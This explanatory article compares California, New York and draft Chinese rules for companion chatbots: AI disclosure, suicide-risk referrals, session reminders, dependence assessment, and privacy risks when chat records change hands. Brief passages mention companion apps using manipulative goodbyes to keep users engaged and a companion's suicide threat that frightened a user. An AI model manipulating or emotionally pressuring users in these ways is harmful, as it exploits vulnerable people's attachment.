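California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

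From July 2027, operators must report the number of crisis referrals they made to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the act has no equivalent requirement to measure dependence. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must tell all users, not only minors, that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

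China's regulator has gone much further. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI services that would require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, while protecting their privacy. Providers that found extreme emotions or addiction would have to intervene. Regulators can change a draft before it takes effect, so an operator in China has to work from the measures in force.

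| Duty | California | New York | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to signs of suicide risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a human taking over in explicit cases |
| Remind users during long sessions | Known minors, every three hours | Everyone, every three hours | Everyone, after two hours |
| Assess dependence | No | No | Yes |
| Let users leave without obstruction | No | No | Yes |

The Chinese draft also forbids providers from designing apps to replace human contact or encourage dependence. Its rule on leaving would apply directly to the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues measured, and regulators could enforce it by testing the app without reading anyone's chats.

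The duty to assess dependence is harder to meet well. The draft sets no instrument, cut-off or required accuracy, so a provider could comply by using a classifier that nobody has checked against an interview, or by counting hours, which would mostly flag enthusiastic users. The law would be more useful if it required providers to publish their method and its error rates.

The two American laws require much less, but they mainly address dangers that are easier to recognise and for which crisis services already exist. An operator can meet their requirements without screening for over-attachment. Reminding users every three hours that the companion is an AI is unlikely to reduce attachment much, since the woman who was frightened by her companion's suicide threat knew that it wasn't real.

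### When the chats change hands

If an operator is sold or goes bankrupt, its chat records may pass to a new owner along with the rest of the business. The new owner may not keep the operator's promises about how those records will be used.

Those records can be intimate. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, people wrote about affairs, family conflict, sexuality and not wanting to live. Users who tell a companion similar things have chosen the company that runs it, but they may know nothing about the next owner.

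If an operator that has screened its users is sold, the buyer could receive a list of those who find it hardest to leave. The buyer could use the list to offer help, but could also use it to decide whom to charge more. An operator should delete the codes as soon as the screening rule no longer needs them, keep them out of advertising and sales systems, and commit in its terms to destroying them before any sale. Users should also be able to delete their chats, and doing so should delete any labels derived from them.
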